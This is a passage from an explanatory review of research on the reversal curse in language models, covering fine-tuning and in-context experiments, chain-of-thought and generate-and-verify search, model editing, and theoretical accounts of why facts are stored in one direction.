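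On reverse questions after name-first training, the same instruction lowered the average from 70% to 50%. LLaMA2-13B-chat fell from 70.3% to 48.9%, and Vicuna-13B fell from 72.3% to 33.0%, not far above chance. A plausible reason is that the prompt asks for only one fact, so the model has to pick one of the four names before it writes anything about that person. If it picks the wrong name, it can copy the description from the question, as happened with Xavier Pendleton. When it answers directly, it may be able to compare all four names at once.

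The researchers did not test this explanation. They also did not ask the models to recall a fact about each option in turn, which would have been a better test of chain-of-thought because the models could have checked every name before choosing. The result therefore suggests that writing down a single fact does not help, but it does not show that chain-of-thought fails in general.

The instruction helped somewhat on forward questions after description-first training, but the average reached only 40%. The same models scored 85% to 94% when the questions included no options. Most of their recalled facts still started with a name, which probably explains the small gain.

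### Attempts to train the habit away

If models usually start from names, more training might teach them to start from descriptions when that works better. The researchers tried several ways to teach this with the description-first facts. They first trained for longer, increasing the number of passes through the data from 3 to 20, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed near 25%.

A further experiment added a second group of invented celebrities, again with the description before the name, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about them. The models learned these questions either together with the facts or afterwards. Some of the training answers included a written recall step, but the models had to answer the test questions directly. They improved on new questions about the added celebrities but stayed near chance on questions about the original ones. In Allen-Zhu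 and Li's experiments, by contrast, practice on half of the population carried over to the other half as long as the questions needed only forward lookups.

The researchers also tried a different training objective, in which the model fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. After name-first training, this greatly improved scores on open reverse questions, to 92.1% for LLaMA2-7B-chat and 87.9% for LLaMA2-13B-chat. But after description-first training, the two models got only 24.5% to 33.2% of the multiple-choice questions right. So a model may learn to recall a fact in both directions and still start from an unhelpful place.

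Models may learn to start from names because ordinary text often does. The researchers had a language model classify about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention a person, and the person's name was the subject in 76.9% of the valid sentences. This is consistent with the explanation, but the researchers could not test it directly, because that would require access to the models' pretraining data or training a new model from scratch.

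### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Berglund and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models after they had learned the whole dataset, but showed the other models one fact at a time, right before the question, so the two tests differed in the number of facts as well as their source. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions in both cases. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because very long prompts made the model less accurate.

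One dataset was the collection of invented celebrities. For each description, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the right name and three wrong ones. The prompt did not list these four names, so the model could not look up each one in turn as it could in a multiple-choice question. A model with no knowledge of the facts would score about 25%.

With the dataset in the prompt, Gemini scored close to 100% on the reverse questions. It could find the relevant sentence among many others from the description alone, even though the sentence started with the name. A language model can therefore search from description to name easily when the fact is in its context, but has difficulty when the fact is only in its weights.

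The fine-tuned model scored near zero, well below chance. Lampinen and colleagues explain that it always chose names it had been trained to produce. These belonged to other celebrities, whose facts had appeared in both orders. The near-zero score partly reflects this bias, so it exaggerates the difference between the two conditions.

Chaudhry and colleagues' later test of Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided this problem because the model had practised all the names. The researchers also scored the name the model wrote instead of comparing probabilities. The fine-tuned model still failed when it answered without reasoning, even with 16 attempts at each question. Sixteen random guesses from the 120 names would include the right one about 12% of the time, so the model was probably repeating a few wrong names. Results were again best when the whole dataset was in the prompt.

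Putting the dataset in the prompt beat fine-tuning by less in some of Lampinen and colleagues' other tests than it had in the celebrity test. One of these used 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The researchers suspected that the nonsense words made a long prompt harder for the model to use, so they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Accuracy with the dataset in the prompt then dropped considerably.

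Model size also matters. On some tests of logical inference, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on those facts. So having the right text in the prompt makes the inference possible but does not guarantee it, especially when the model is weaker or the prompt is long and unfamiliar.

### When fine-tuning did produce reversals

The same study also found a case where fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on the real world but with invented words for everything, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. Translated into real words, one article might state that "birds include eagles", and the researchers would then test whether the model could infer that eagles are a type of bird.

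After fine-tuning, Gemini scored above chance on such questions, though having the articles in the prompt still worked moderately better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the other articles gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, if the training text also states that eagles have wings, and wings usually go with birds, the model can associate eagles with birds without reversing the original sentence.

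A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a larger version of the hierarchy, with 1,100 categories, and tested them on questions with 64 options each. In one version of the test, similar categories shared many properties, so the model could often find the answer by association. In the other, the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one and shared most of these properties. The models reversed facts fairly well in the first version but did worse in the second.

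This kind of success relies on a weaker inference than the non-strict reversals that Chaudhry and colleagues describe, because having wings makes an animal likely to be a bird but doesn't prove it. In both cases, the model reaches the answer by using other facts in the direction it learned them. It has no such facts about the invented celebrities. Real people and places come with many related facts, so a correct reverse answer about a real person or place doesn't show that the model can reverse a stored fact directly.

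### Putting the training document back in the prompt

*Latent learning* also tests whether a model that has already trained on a fact can reverse it once the original document is back in its prompt. The title refers to classic experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right place later, when they needed them. The rats had learned something before it was useful to them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models usually can't use knowledge in their weights this way, and they treat the reversal curse as one example of this failure.

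They illustrate the argument with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". The table gives their predictions for a model that has seen this fact only in that order.

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct answers would show that the model has stored the fact, understands the reverse question and can reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt. The wrong answer in the last case would then have to come from the model not using the stored sentence to answer the question.

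To test this, the researchers trained 12-layer models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The facts used 20 relations, each with an inverse, so "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The training text included all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse. The researchers tested the models on the 200 missing reversals. About an eighth of the training documents stated a fact in both orders, which gave the models practice at reversing a sentence in context.

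The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse them in context, but they scored close to zero on the missing reversals, even though they had seen the other 99% of the facts in both orders. This makes it less likely that Berglund and colleagues' models failed because they had seen only 30 facts in both orders.

The researchers then trained similar models with stored training documents added to the prompt. At least one document contained the fact needed for the current example, and the others were irrelevant. The researchers call this oracle retrieval because they already know which document is relevant and select it for the model. These models could read the fact in the prompt instead of recalling it from their weights, and they did very well on the missing reversals.

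In control experiments, giving a model only irrelevant documents did not help, so the benefit did not come from more varied prompts. Training with much larger batches did not help either, even though those models learned from far more tokens.

However, the models had to learn to use the extra documents. When the researchers removed the training documents that stated a fact in both orders, a model with the relevant document in its prompt answered only about 12% of the missing reversals correctly. Like the GPT-2 results, this shows that models need training examples to learn to reverse a sentence in context. Large language models probably see many such examples in ordinary text, which often states the same fact in more than one way.

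### Where a written step could replace the document

Another experiment in *Latent learning* covers a case in which a model might be able to supply the missing document itself. It used 4,096 invented codebooks, each with an identifier and a list of which symbol stands for which. For some codebooks, the training text listed certain pairs of symbols but never used them to encode a message. The models could recite these lists when given the identifier, and could encode messages correctly when the list was in the prompt. Without the list in the prompt, they failed on messages that used those pairs.

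Chain-of-thought should help here. The question includes the codebook's identifier, and the stored list begins with the same identifier, so a model could write out the list and then use it. The researchers did not test this, but the models could already do both steps separately. As with Anya's major, the model would do a forward lookup and then an easy operation.

A reverse question does not give the model the start of the stored sentence, because that sentence begins with the missing name. The models in these experiments could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, and could often recognize the right name when it was listed there. With chain-of-thought alone, the model must recall the sentence or name from its weights, so the ability to reverse text in the prompt is not enough.

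Lampinen and colleagues say their experiments deliberately avoid the problem of finding the right document. A system that can search stored text can find that document as easily for a reverse question as for a forward one. A search for "A Journey Through Time" finds the sentence about Daphne Barrington just as well as a search for her name, because the sentence contains both. Many developers already add search results to a model's prompt. This method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, can avoid the reversal curse when the search finds the relevant text.

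A model that relies on its own memory can't search its training text in this way, and what it writes instead may be false.

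## Theory: why written steps do not reach the missing name

The experiments so far suggest that models fail at reverse questions because they can't retrieve the answer, rather than because of faulty inference. One theoretical explanation is that a written step helps only if training has taught the model to go from the text it already has to that step. Training on an isolated fact about Daphne Barrington doesn't teach the model to go from the film to her name.

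### The argument in five premises

Suppose a model has trained on "A is B" and must now answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

1. The model has to write A at some point, either in its reasoning or as its answer.
2. The same weights produce every token of the reasoning and the answer. Writing gives the model more text to read but does not change what it has stored.
3. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. It does not make A more probable after B.
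4. No chain of other trained facts leads from B to A, so the reversal is strict.
5. Once A is in the text, the model can recall the fact in its original order and see that it matches the question.

If the first four premises are true, nothing the model writes before A can make A more probable than any other name of the same kind, so the model can reach the right name only by guessing. The fifth premise explains why a guess can still be useful and why the failure is in retrieval.

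Some of these premises are easy to check. The model clearly has to write the name when the question is open. Whether other facts lead to the answer depends on the dataset, since many do for real celebrities but none do for the invented ones.

The multiple-choice experiments support the premise that models can recognize the right name. Calderon and colleagues found similar results with real facts and stronger models. When their questions listed the possible answers, nine models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that the models know the association in both directions. But as with the invented celebrities, the models could get the same scores by recalling forward from each option, so the result is also compatible with their storing the association in only one direction.

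That leaves the premises about what writing can add and what training stores.

### What a written step can add

Let r stand for any reasoning that a model might write before its answer. The chance that it then gives the right name is

P(name | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(name | question, r),

where the sum runs over every possible r. For reasoning to help, the model must be likely to write some text r, and the name must be more probable after r than it was before. Allen-Zhu and Li's hints met both conditions. In a strict reversal, the original sentence meets only the second, because it starts with the missing name and the model is unlikely to write it.

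Even the words within a name can depend on the order in which a model learned them. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes models that can't produce a person's last name until they have written the first name. The first name then works as a very short chain-of-thought. It helps because the model has learned to go from first name to last name, but the model still has to find the first name some other way.

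Writing out steps also gives a model more computation, regardless of what the words mean. This could help if the model can search its memory internally while it writes. Allen-Zhu and Li found that meaningless padding did not help their models rank majors, but they did not test padding on reverse questions. So the argument depends mostly on whether training leaves no link from B to A.

### Why training strengthens only one direction

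Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out what training does to the weights of two very simple models. (They are not the group that tested models on fathers and sons.)

The simpler one is a bilinear model, which reads one token x and predicts the next token y. It represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and gives each possible next token the score

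score(y | x) = xᵀΘy,

where Θ is a grid of adjustable weights. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the easiest case, each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Θ is then just a table with a row for the token the model has read and a column for each token that might follow.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps to make the correct next token more probable. When the training pair is (x, y), one step adds η(1 − p) to the cell in row x and column y, where p is the current probability of y and η sets the step size. It also subtracts η times each other token's probability from that token's cell in row x, and leaves all other rows unchanged.

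For example, imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens, with "Journey" and "Melodies" standing for the two invented works. All the weights start at zero, so every token has a 25% chance of coming next. After one step on "Daphne → Journey" with η = 1, the table looks like this:

| Token read | Daphne next | Journey next | Uriah next | Melodies next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
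| Journey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uriah | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Melodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Journey" after "Daphne" rose from 25% to about 48%. The probability of "Daphne" after "Journey" is still 25%, because it depends on the Journey row, which hasn't changed. More training on the same pair would bring the first probability close to 100% and leave the second at 25%.

Berglund and colleagues had sketched the same idea for full-size models. An update on "A is B" may change how the model represents A to include information about B. It would make sense for the update to change the representation of B as well, but they call it "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A. A training objective could always reward both orders, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

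Real token vectors are not this tidy, so an update for one token can slightly affect others. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analyse random vectors with many dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular to each other. Their model sees many pairs in both orders and one pair in only one order. If L is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and L_rev is the loss on the missing reversal, they prove that with high probability

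L_rev(now) / L_rev(start) ≥ (L(now) / L(start))^ε.

ε can be made as small as needed by giving the vectors enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training could cut the loss on the training text to a thousandth of its starting value, and the loss on the missing reversal would still be at least 93% of its starting value. The result also holds for a pretrained model, as long as it does not yet make strong predictions about the new pairs.

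The second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. Some pairs appear in both orders, so the training text contains many examples of how the two relations correspond. For pairs that appear in only one order, Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in that order but never exceeds 1/M in the other, which is the chance of picking the right token at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

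They then trained real 24-layer models in the style of GPT-2 on similar sentences. The training data included 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models had learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but the right answers to the 60 missing reversals were no more probable than before, and sometimes less. The curse also appeared in models with 12 and 48 layers, and when each name consisted of two or three tokens. But in a preliminary test, models of the same kind learned to complete a reversed sentence when the original sentence came just before it.

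### Why chains work and a lone reversal does not

The same mathematics shows why chain-of-thought is sometimes necessary. Zhu and colleagues consider a model that has learned "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences and must infer that A leads indirectly to C. They prove that the one-layer model comes to assign each trained step a probability close to 1, while the probability of going directly from A to C stays at or below 1/M. Training strengthens the weights from A to B and from B to C, but not the weight from A to C.

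Writing out the middle step lets the model get from A to C. The model reads A and writes B, and once B is in the text it can use the row for B to write C. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 81% of the time. The 24-layer models also failed to go directly from A to C when they had seen only the separate steps.

Zhu and colleagues' model suggests that chain-of thought will not help with a reversal, although they do not analyse that case. After training on "Daphne → Journey", the Journey row is still all zeros, so the model has learned nothing about what follows "Journey" and has no useful step to write. Adding "Journey → prize" and "prize → Daphne" to the training text would give it a route from "Journey" to "Daphne". In general, chain-of-thought can reach a name if trained links lead from the question to that name, each in the direction the model learned.

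In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the three items in each chain shared a token, and the models learned to get from the first item to the last without writing the middle one. Zhu and colleagues did not test this on reversals, but a surname that a mother and son happen to share might similarly help a model connect them.

### The information is there, but the model has to search for it

The weights contain the answer to the reverse question. In the small table above, the 0.75 is in the Daphne row and the Journey column. A person looking at the table could find Daphne by going down the Journey column, but the model can't do that because it uses the entries along a row to predict the next token.

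Bayes' rule gives a more general version of this point. If a is a name and b is a description, then

P(a | b) = P(b | a) P(a) / Σ P(b | a′) P(a′),

where the sum runs over every possible name a′. P(b | a) is the forward lookup, or how probable the description is given the name. P(a) is how probable the name is before the description is taken into account. A model trained on name-first text learns both of these, so in principle it has everything it needs to find the name.

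However, the sum requires a forward lookup for every possible name. Suppose there are 120 equally likely names, and the model gives the description a probability of 90% after the right name and 0.1% after each wrong one. Bayes' rule then gives the right name a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 119 × 0.001), or about 88%. With a million names and the same probabilities for the description, this falls to 0.09%, because the small contributions from the wrong names add up. To restore the 88%, the description's average probability after a wrong name would have to be about one in 8 million. So a larger search takes longer and also needs much more accurate recall.

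Ordinary training on name-first text does not reward a model for doing this calculation internally. The model can do a rough version in writing through generate-and-verify, but the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the number of names. The table assumes 25 tokens per candidate, enough for a name, a recalled fact and a short comparison.

| Possible names | Tokens to check all of them | Average if the model stops at the right name |
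|---|---|---|
| 30 | 750 | about 400 |
| 120 | 3,000 | about 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 million | about 1.25 million |
| 1,000,000 | 25 million | about 12.5 million |

Searching through 120 names is practical, and Chaudhry and colleagues later trained a model to attempt it. Searching through a million is impractical unless the model can narrow them down. If clues in the question cut the million people to 1,000, checking them all takes 25,000 tokens. Questions about real people often contain such clues, for example a nationality or a profession, but the randomly paired descriptions of the invented celebrities do not.

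### Evidence of one-way storage in larger models

The theory describes very small models, but several kinds of research suggest that larger models also store facts in one direction. Grosse and colleagues report their influence estimates in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Their method also works on training texts the researchers write themselves, without retraining the model for each one.

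In one test, Grosse and colleagues measured how much various training texts would help a model complete the invented sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the name "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings of the full sentence had a strong influence as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. The influence was much weaker when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia".

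They then deleted the words about the presidency from the name-first version, and its influence stayed about the same. Its small remaining effect therefore seems to come from making the name more familiar rather than from linking it to the presidency. A sentence about an invented substance called Gleem showed the same pattern.

Translation showed a similar effect. For a query asking for a Mandarin translation of English text, Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin before the English in a training text reduced that text's influence by at least a factor of ten. In their published example, the influence score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores gives a roughly tenfold fall.

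One suggested mechanism depends on the layers of a transformer. The lower layers process the words that the model has already read, while the upper layers work out the details of the next word. Training on a name-first sentence changes how the lower layers process the name and how the upper layers predict the description. A reverse question needs the lower layers to process the description and the upper layers to predict the name, and the layers do not share weights, so the training does not carry over. If this is right, it also explains what a written step does in a chain of facts. The lower layers can process a word once the model has written it, but the model must first be able to predict that word.

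Model editing, which changes one fact a model has learned without retraining it on all its data, provides another test. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits also work in reverse. One of their edits changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". If the model has fully learned the change, it should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England.

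The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA-3 8B after edits by six methods. Before the edits, every reverse score was zero, because the researchers had removed any examples where the model already gave the new answer.

| Method | Where the new fact goes | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| MEMIT | Weights | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
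| ROME | Weights | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE | Added memory | 98.6 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
| IKE | Prompt | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The four methods that changed the model's existing weights almost always worked forwards and almost never in reverse. Models did better when asked whether the capital of England is Paris, which fits the theory because that question contains the name Paris, from which the model can recall the edited fact. Most of their answers were still wrong, so having the right name in the question does not guarantee that a model will use the facts it has learned about that name.

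This is a harder test than the one with invented celebrities, because the model has already learned that London is the capital of England. The old answer competes with the new one, which helps explain why IKE reached only 51.8% on open questions with the new fact in the prompt. In most of its errors, the model gave the old answer. But competition can't fully explain the other methods' failures, because after most of those edits the new reverse answer was no more probable than before, and in some cases less probable.

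The editing results also call for caution because ROME and MEMIT find where a model seems to store a fact and change the weights there. An edit that works in only one direction might reflect the method rather than how models normally store facts. The fine-tuning result helps because it shows the same failure after ordinary training on the new fact.

This explanation is also consistent with research on how models recall facts. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Geva and colleagues, who describe facts in transformers as directed key-value pairs. The key is a pattern that part of the network detects in the text, and the value is what that part then adds to the prediction. Similarly, a printed phone book makes it easy to look up a number from a name, but finding a name from a number means reading through the entries.

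*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a fact is available in a model and whether the model can access it from a given question. A model may use an edited fact when a question mentions one side of it, yet the edit may have no effect when the question mentions the other side. This can happen even in diffusion models, which do not have to write from left to right.

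### What the simple models leave out

Zhu and colleagues' proofs rest on strong assumptions. In the one-layer model, each name is a single token, each sentence has three tokens and all the weights start at zero. The proof for random vectors requires the number of dimensions to grow with the fourth power of the number of pairs, multiplied by a constant of a million. Real models have far fewer dimensions, although the researchers' experiments also showed the curse in much smaller models.

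Two other simplifications affect what the proof can show. The three-token model's prediction depends only on the first token and not on the relation, so no number of examples could teach it a general rule about how "→" and "←" correspond. Zhu and colleagues also treat each cell of the weight table as if training could change it independently. In a real transformer, the cells come from multiplying several smaller grids of weights, so learning one fact can affect predictions about others. Learning a fact in one direction could therefore affect the model's predictions in the other direction.

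*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both points in another one-layer model. The model's prediction depends on the relation as well as the name, and its table is the product of two grids that training changes together. The model is also built to treat the two relations as opposites. After training in only one direction, it still gives the right name exactly the same score as every other candidate. The curse therefore does not depend on treating the cells as independent.

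Ma and colleagues prove that their model can answer reverse questions if the training data includes sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". One-way storage therefore results from the architecture, the data and the training method together, and changing one of them may be enough to remove it. Jeon and colleagues show how a one-layer model that learns by filling in hidden words can store information that is useful in both directions.

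Some researchers have found signs that models can learn to represent facts in a less one-sided way. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links weaker forms of the curse to a particular mathematical structure inside the model. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) asks whether the curse comes from difficulty with binding, or connecting different pieces of information about the same thing. In its experiments, models that had learned to reverse facts could also combine several stored facts without writing out the steps, so the failure to get from A to C directly is not inevitable either.

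The evidence from larger models has limits too. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around a model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues warn that this method may miss more complex changes over a full training run, and that models might learn to generalize across word orders in ways it can't detect. Berglund and colleagues also allow that a model could learn from experience to store facts symmetrically. One-way storage is therefore well supported for ordinary training on isolated facts, but not proven for every large model.

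### What would refute the explanation

Researchers could test a prediction of this explanation by training a model on a million invented people, each with a unique description that always comes after the name. They would pair the names and descriptions at random and include no other facts that could lead from one to the other. They would then ask reverse questions and let the model write 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

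If each name takes 25 tokens, the model has room for 40. Forty random guesses would include the right name in 0.004% of cases. If the right name appeared in 5% of the answers, the model must have some way to get from the description to the name, and the explanation would be wrong.

In a more sensitive test, researchers could stop the model just before it first writes a name and compare the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues did for direct answers. If the right name became more probable as the reasoning got longer, before it had appeared, that would contradict the theory.

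Success with a short list of names would not refute the explanation, because a model can check 120 names one by one. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall steeply between 100 names and 100,000 when the amount of reasoning stays the same. If accuracy hardly changed, the model could not be relying on guesses.

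## Training models to search their own memory

Training a model to reason about its own stored facts might help it answer reverse questions. Chaudhry and colleagues tried this in 2026 with invented facts. Their model became much better at questions it could answer by chaining several facts, but strict reversals remained hard.

### Three stages of training

The researchers started with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already write long chains of thought. They first fine-tuned it on the new facts, mixing in its original instruction and reasoning data so it would keep those skills.

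Next, they trained it on a few examples of the kind of reasoning they wanted. A more capable model wrote the examples after being given the correct answers, and the researchers threw out any that ended in a wrong answer. The examples came from only ten questions for one dataset and fewer than five names for the other.

The instructions for writing the examples take the reversal curse into account. While thinking about France, the writer is allowed to recall facts that have France as their subject, such as which landmark France is most famous for, but not that the Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark in France, because that sentence is about the tower. Each example starts from the subject of the question and follows facts from there. If that doesn't produce an answer, the writer switches to generate-and-verify.

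The writer also had to make confident mistakes and then correct them, presumably so that the student would learn to catch its own errors. The writer was not allowed to put "Ah yes!" before a correct guess, because that would show that it already had the answer.

In the last stage, the model answered many questions, and reinforcement learning made its reasoning more probable when the final answer was correct. Some questions required inference, while others asked for facts exactly as the model had learned them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that sometimes leads to a correct answer, so it helps if the model has already seen examples of a workable method.

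### Chaining facts

One dataset was a simplified version of the invented hierarchy that Lampinen and colleagues had built. Each structure had seven categories, and the researchers made 50 copies with different made-up names, for 350 categories in all. They wrote 7,140 documents about these categories and used 974 questions for reinforcement learning. Translated into real words, the test questions included the following types:

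- **Syllogisms:** If dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, then dogs are warm-blooded.
- **Non-strict reversals:** The model has learned that dogs are mammals and must list the mammals. It might also have learned that mammals include canines and that canines include dogs, which gives it another way to reach the answer.
- **Strict reversals:** The model must list the mammals, but the only fact linking dogs to mammals is "dogs are mammals".
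- **Categories with one known fact:** If the model knows only that whales are mammals, it can still work out that they are warm-blooded.

The researchers compared thinking with fine-tuning alone, with data augmentation, and with putting the whole dataset in the prompt. To augment the data, they put the whole dataset in a model's prompt, had the model write out further facts that followed from it, and added these to the training text.

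They also trained the fine-tuned and augmented models with reinforcement learning but without any written reasoning. This control was important because reinforcement learning can improve recall by itself, and that gain could be mistaken for a gain from thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer factual questions directly, and their accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level.

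The model had to list every valid answer to each question. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model can get a fairly high F1 without making the inference. Suppose a question has four right answers, three of which appeared in the training text. A model that lists only those three has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is 0.86 even though it missed the one answer that required inference. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measured recall on only the answers absent from the training text, and found the same overall pattern.

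Thinking worked much better than augmentation on syllogisms, on non-strict reversals and on categories with one known fact. On syllogisms, it did about as well as having the whole dataset in the prompt. In all these cases the model can reach the answer through forward lookups, so theory predicts that chain-of-thought should help.

On strict reversals, augmentation did better than thinking at first. The researchers think this is because the augmented training text included the facts being tested. If so, the model did not have to reverse anything, because it had already been trained on the answers in the right order.

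To check this, they taught the models a second hierarchy with different names, in another 7,140 documents that they neither augmented nor used for reinforcement learning. On this hierarchy, the augmented model did no better than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, while thinking worked about as well as it had on the first. Thinking also beat augmentation on strict reversals, but still did far worse than having the facts in the prompt.

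The reasoning training had taught the model a procedure it could use on facts it had never practised with, whereas augmentation had added particular facts. However, the second hierarchy had the same depth, branching and kind of documents as the first. The main change was that five of the seven categories had a different sort of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. The result shows that the procedure transfers to new facts of a familiar kind, but it might work less well on very different material.

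### The celebrity test

The second dataset used 120 invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. The training text gave 30 of them in both orders, 30 with only the description first and 60 with only the name first. The researchers used half of the name-first group for reinforcement learning and tested the model on the other 30. They asked each test question in several wordings and counted only exact matches.

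The researchers gave the model practice at producing the names by adding 120 training examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, without any description. These examples made the names available as guesses but did not link them to the descriptions. This fits with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which found that models learn to answer reverse questions only if training has required them to predict the entity they must name.

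The researchers drew the 120 names at random with replacement, so some may have come up several times and others not at all. If each example kept a single name throughout training, each name had about a 37% chance of being left out. The paraphrased versions of these examples may have included the missing names, but uneven practice could still make some names harder for the model to propose.

Fine-tuning without reasoning failed even with 16 attempts at each question. With reasoning, accuracy was well above chance and improved with more attempts, but it was low on a single attempt, and putting the facts in the prompt still worked best.

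A model with low accuracy on one attempt can score much higher when it gets 16 attempts and only one has to be right. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 56% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 independent attempts. But someone would have to know the answer already to pick out the right attempt, so single-attempt accuracy is a better measure of how useful the model would be.

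The researchers did not test reinforcement learning without reasoning on this dataset, so the comparison with fine-tuning does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone probably does not explain the difference, because the fine-tuned and augmented models in the hierarchy experiments also received it and still did worse than the thinking models on strict reversals of new facts.

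The extra computation from writing might also have helped. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of real-world questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% when it answered directly. Chaudhry and colleagues did not try this on reversals, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from what the model writes.

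Facts about the test names could also leak into the reinforcement learning. The test names were never correct answers during that stage, but the model could still mention them while looking for someone else. If it then gave the right answer, the training would reinforce everything it had written, including what it had said about the test names.

For the hierarchies, the researchers guarded against this by starting questions about each one with a different phrase, so that the model would consider only names from that hierarchy. They did not do this for the celebrities, but they argue that leakage probably made little difference there, because single-attempt accuracy was close to that on strict reversals in the second hierarchy, where they had prevented leakage.

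That argument is indirect, since the two tests use different facts and scoring. But a leak would mostly give the model more practice at recalling descriptions from names. This could inflate the result by making the checking more reliable, but it would not explain why strict reversals remain so hard.

### A search for a free-diver

Chaudhry and colleagues published one successful chain of thought in full. The task was to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, and the answer was Dominic Mullins. The model named 28 different people, and Mullins was the 23rd.

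The model first recalls Cassidy Hammond as the architect of a floating city and rejects the name. It then goes through a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and the first person on Mars. Three times it generates the question of who the diver was, followed each time by a wrong name. The first is Valerie Archer, an oceanographer who discovered an underwater city. The other two are the founder of a restaurant chain and an author.

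When the model reaches Dominic Mullins, it recalls that he swam with the Kraken and identifies the match. It then checks five more people before answering. One of them, Theodore Sterling, is also a record-breaking free-diver, but the model recalls that he reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench and correctly rejects him.

No step in this search requires the model to reverse a fact, because every check is a forward lookup from a name to a description. The model uses the question about the Kraken to decide when to stop, but the question does not seem to lead it to Dominic Mullins.

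This kind of checking works only if the training text at least sometimes gave the name before the description. It did for 90 of the 120 names, including all the test names. For the other 30, recalling a description from a name would itself be a reverse lookup. Uriah Hawthorne may be one of these 30, because Berglund and colleagues always described him before naming him. The model still correctly recalls that he is a composer, but the new experiment divided the names differently, so he may have been in another group.

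The search is also disorganized. The model returns to seven people it had already rejected. It also attributes "Celestial Detective" to both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley, and the discovery of the ancient city of Zanaris to both Carter Graystone and Cora Bellingham. Each description in the dataset belongs to only one person, so at least two of these four attributions are wrong. In another case, the model credits Kyle Northwood with founding a restaurant chain, then corrects the founder to Bridget Marston.

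None of these mistakes affected the answer, because none of the false descriptions mentioned the Kraken. The same kind of mistake about Dominic Mullins would have made the model reject him.

The example may not be typical, since the researchers chose it because it succeeded. A random list of 28 of the 120 names would include the right one only 23% of the time. The model probably had room to check all 120 names, since that would take roughly 3,000 tokens and training allowed sequences of up to 8,192. On other questions, it may have stopped too early or accepted the wrong person.

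### How often guessing and checking works

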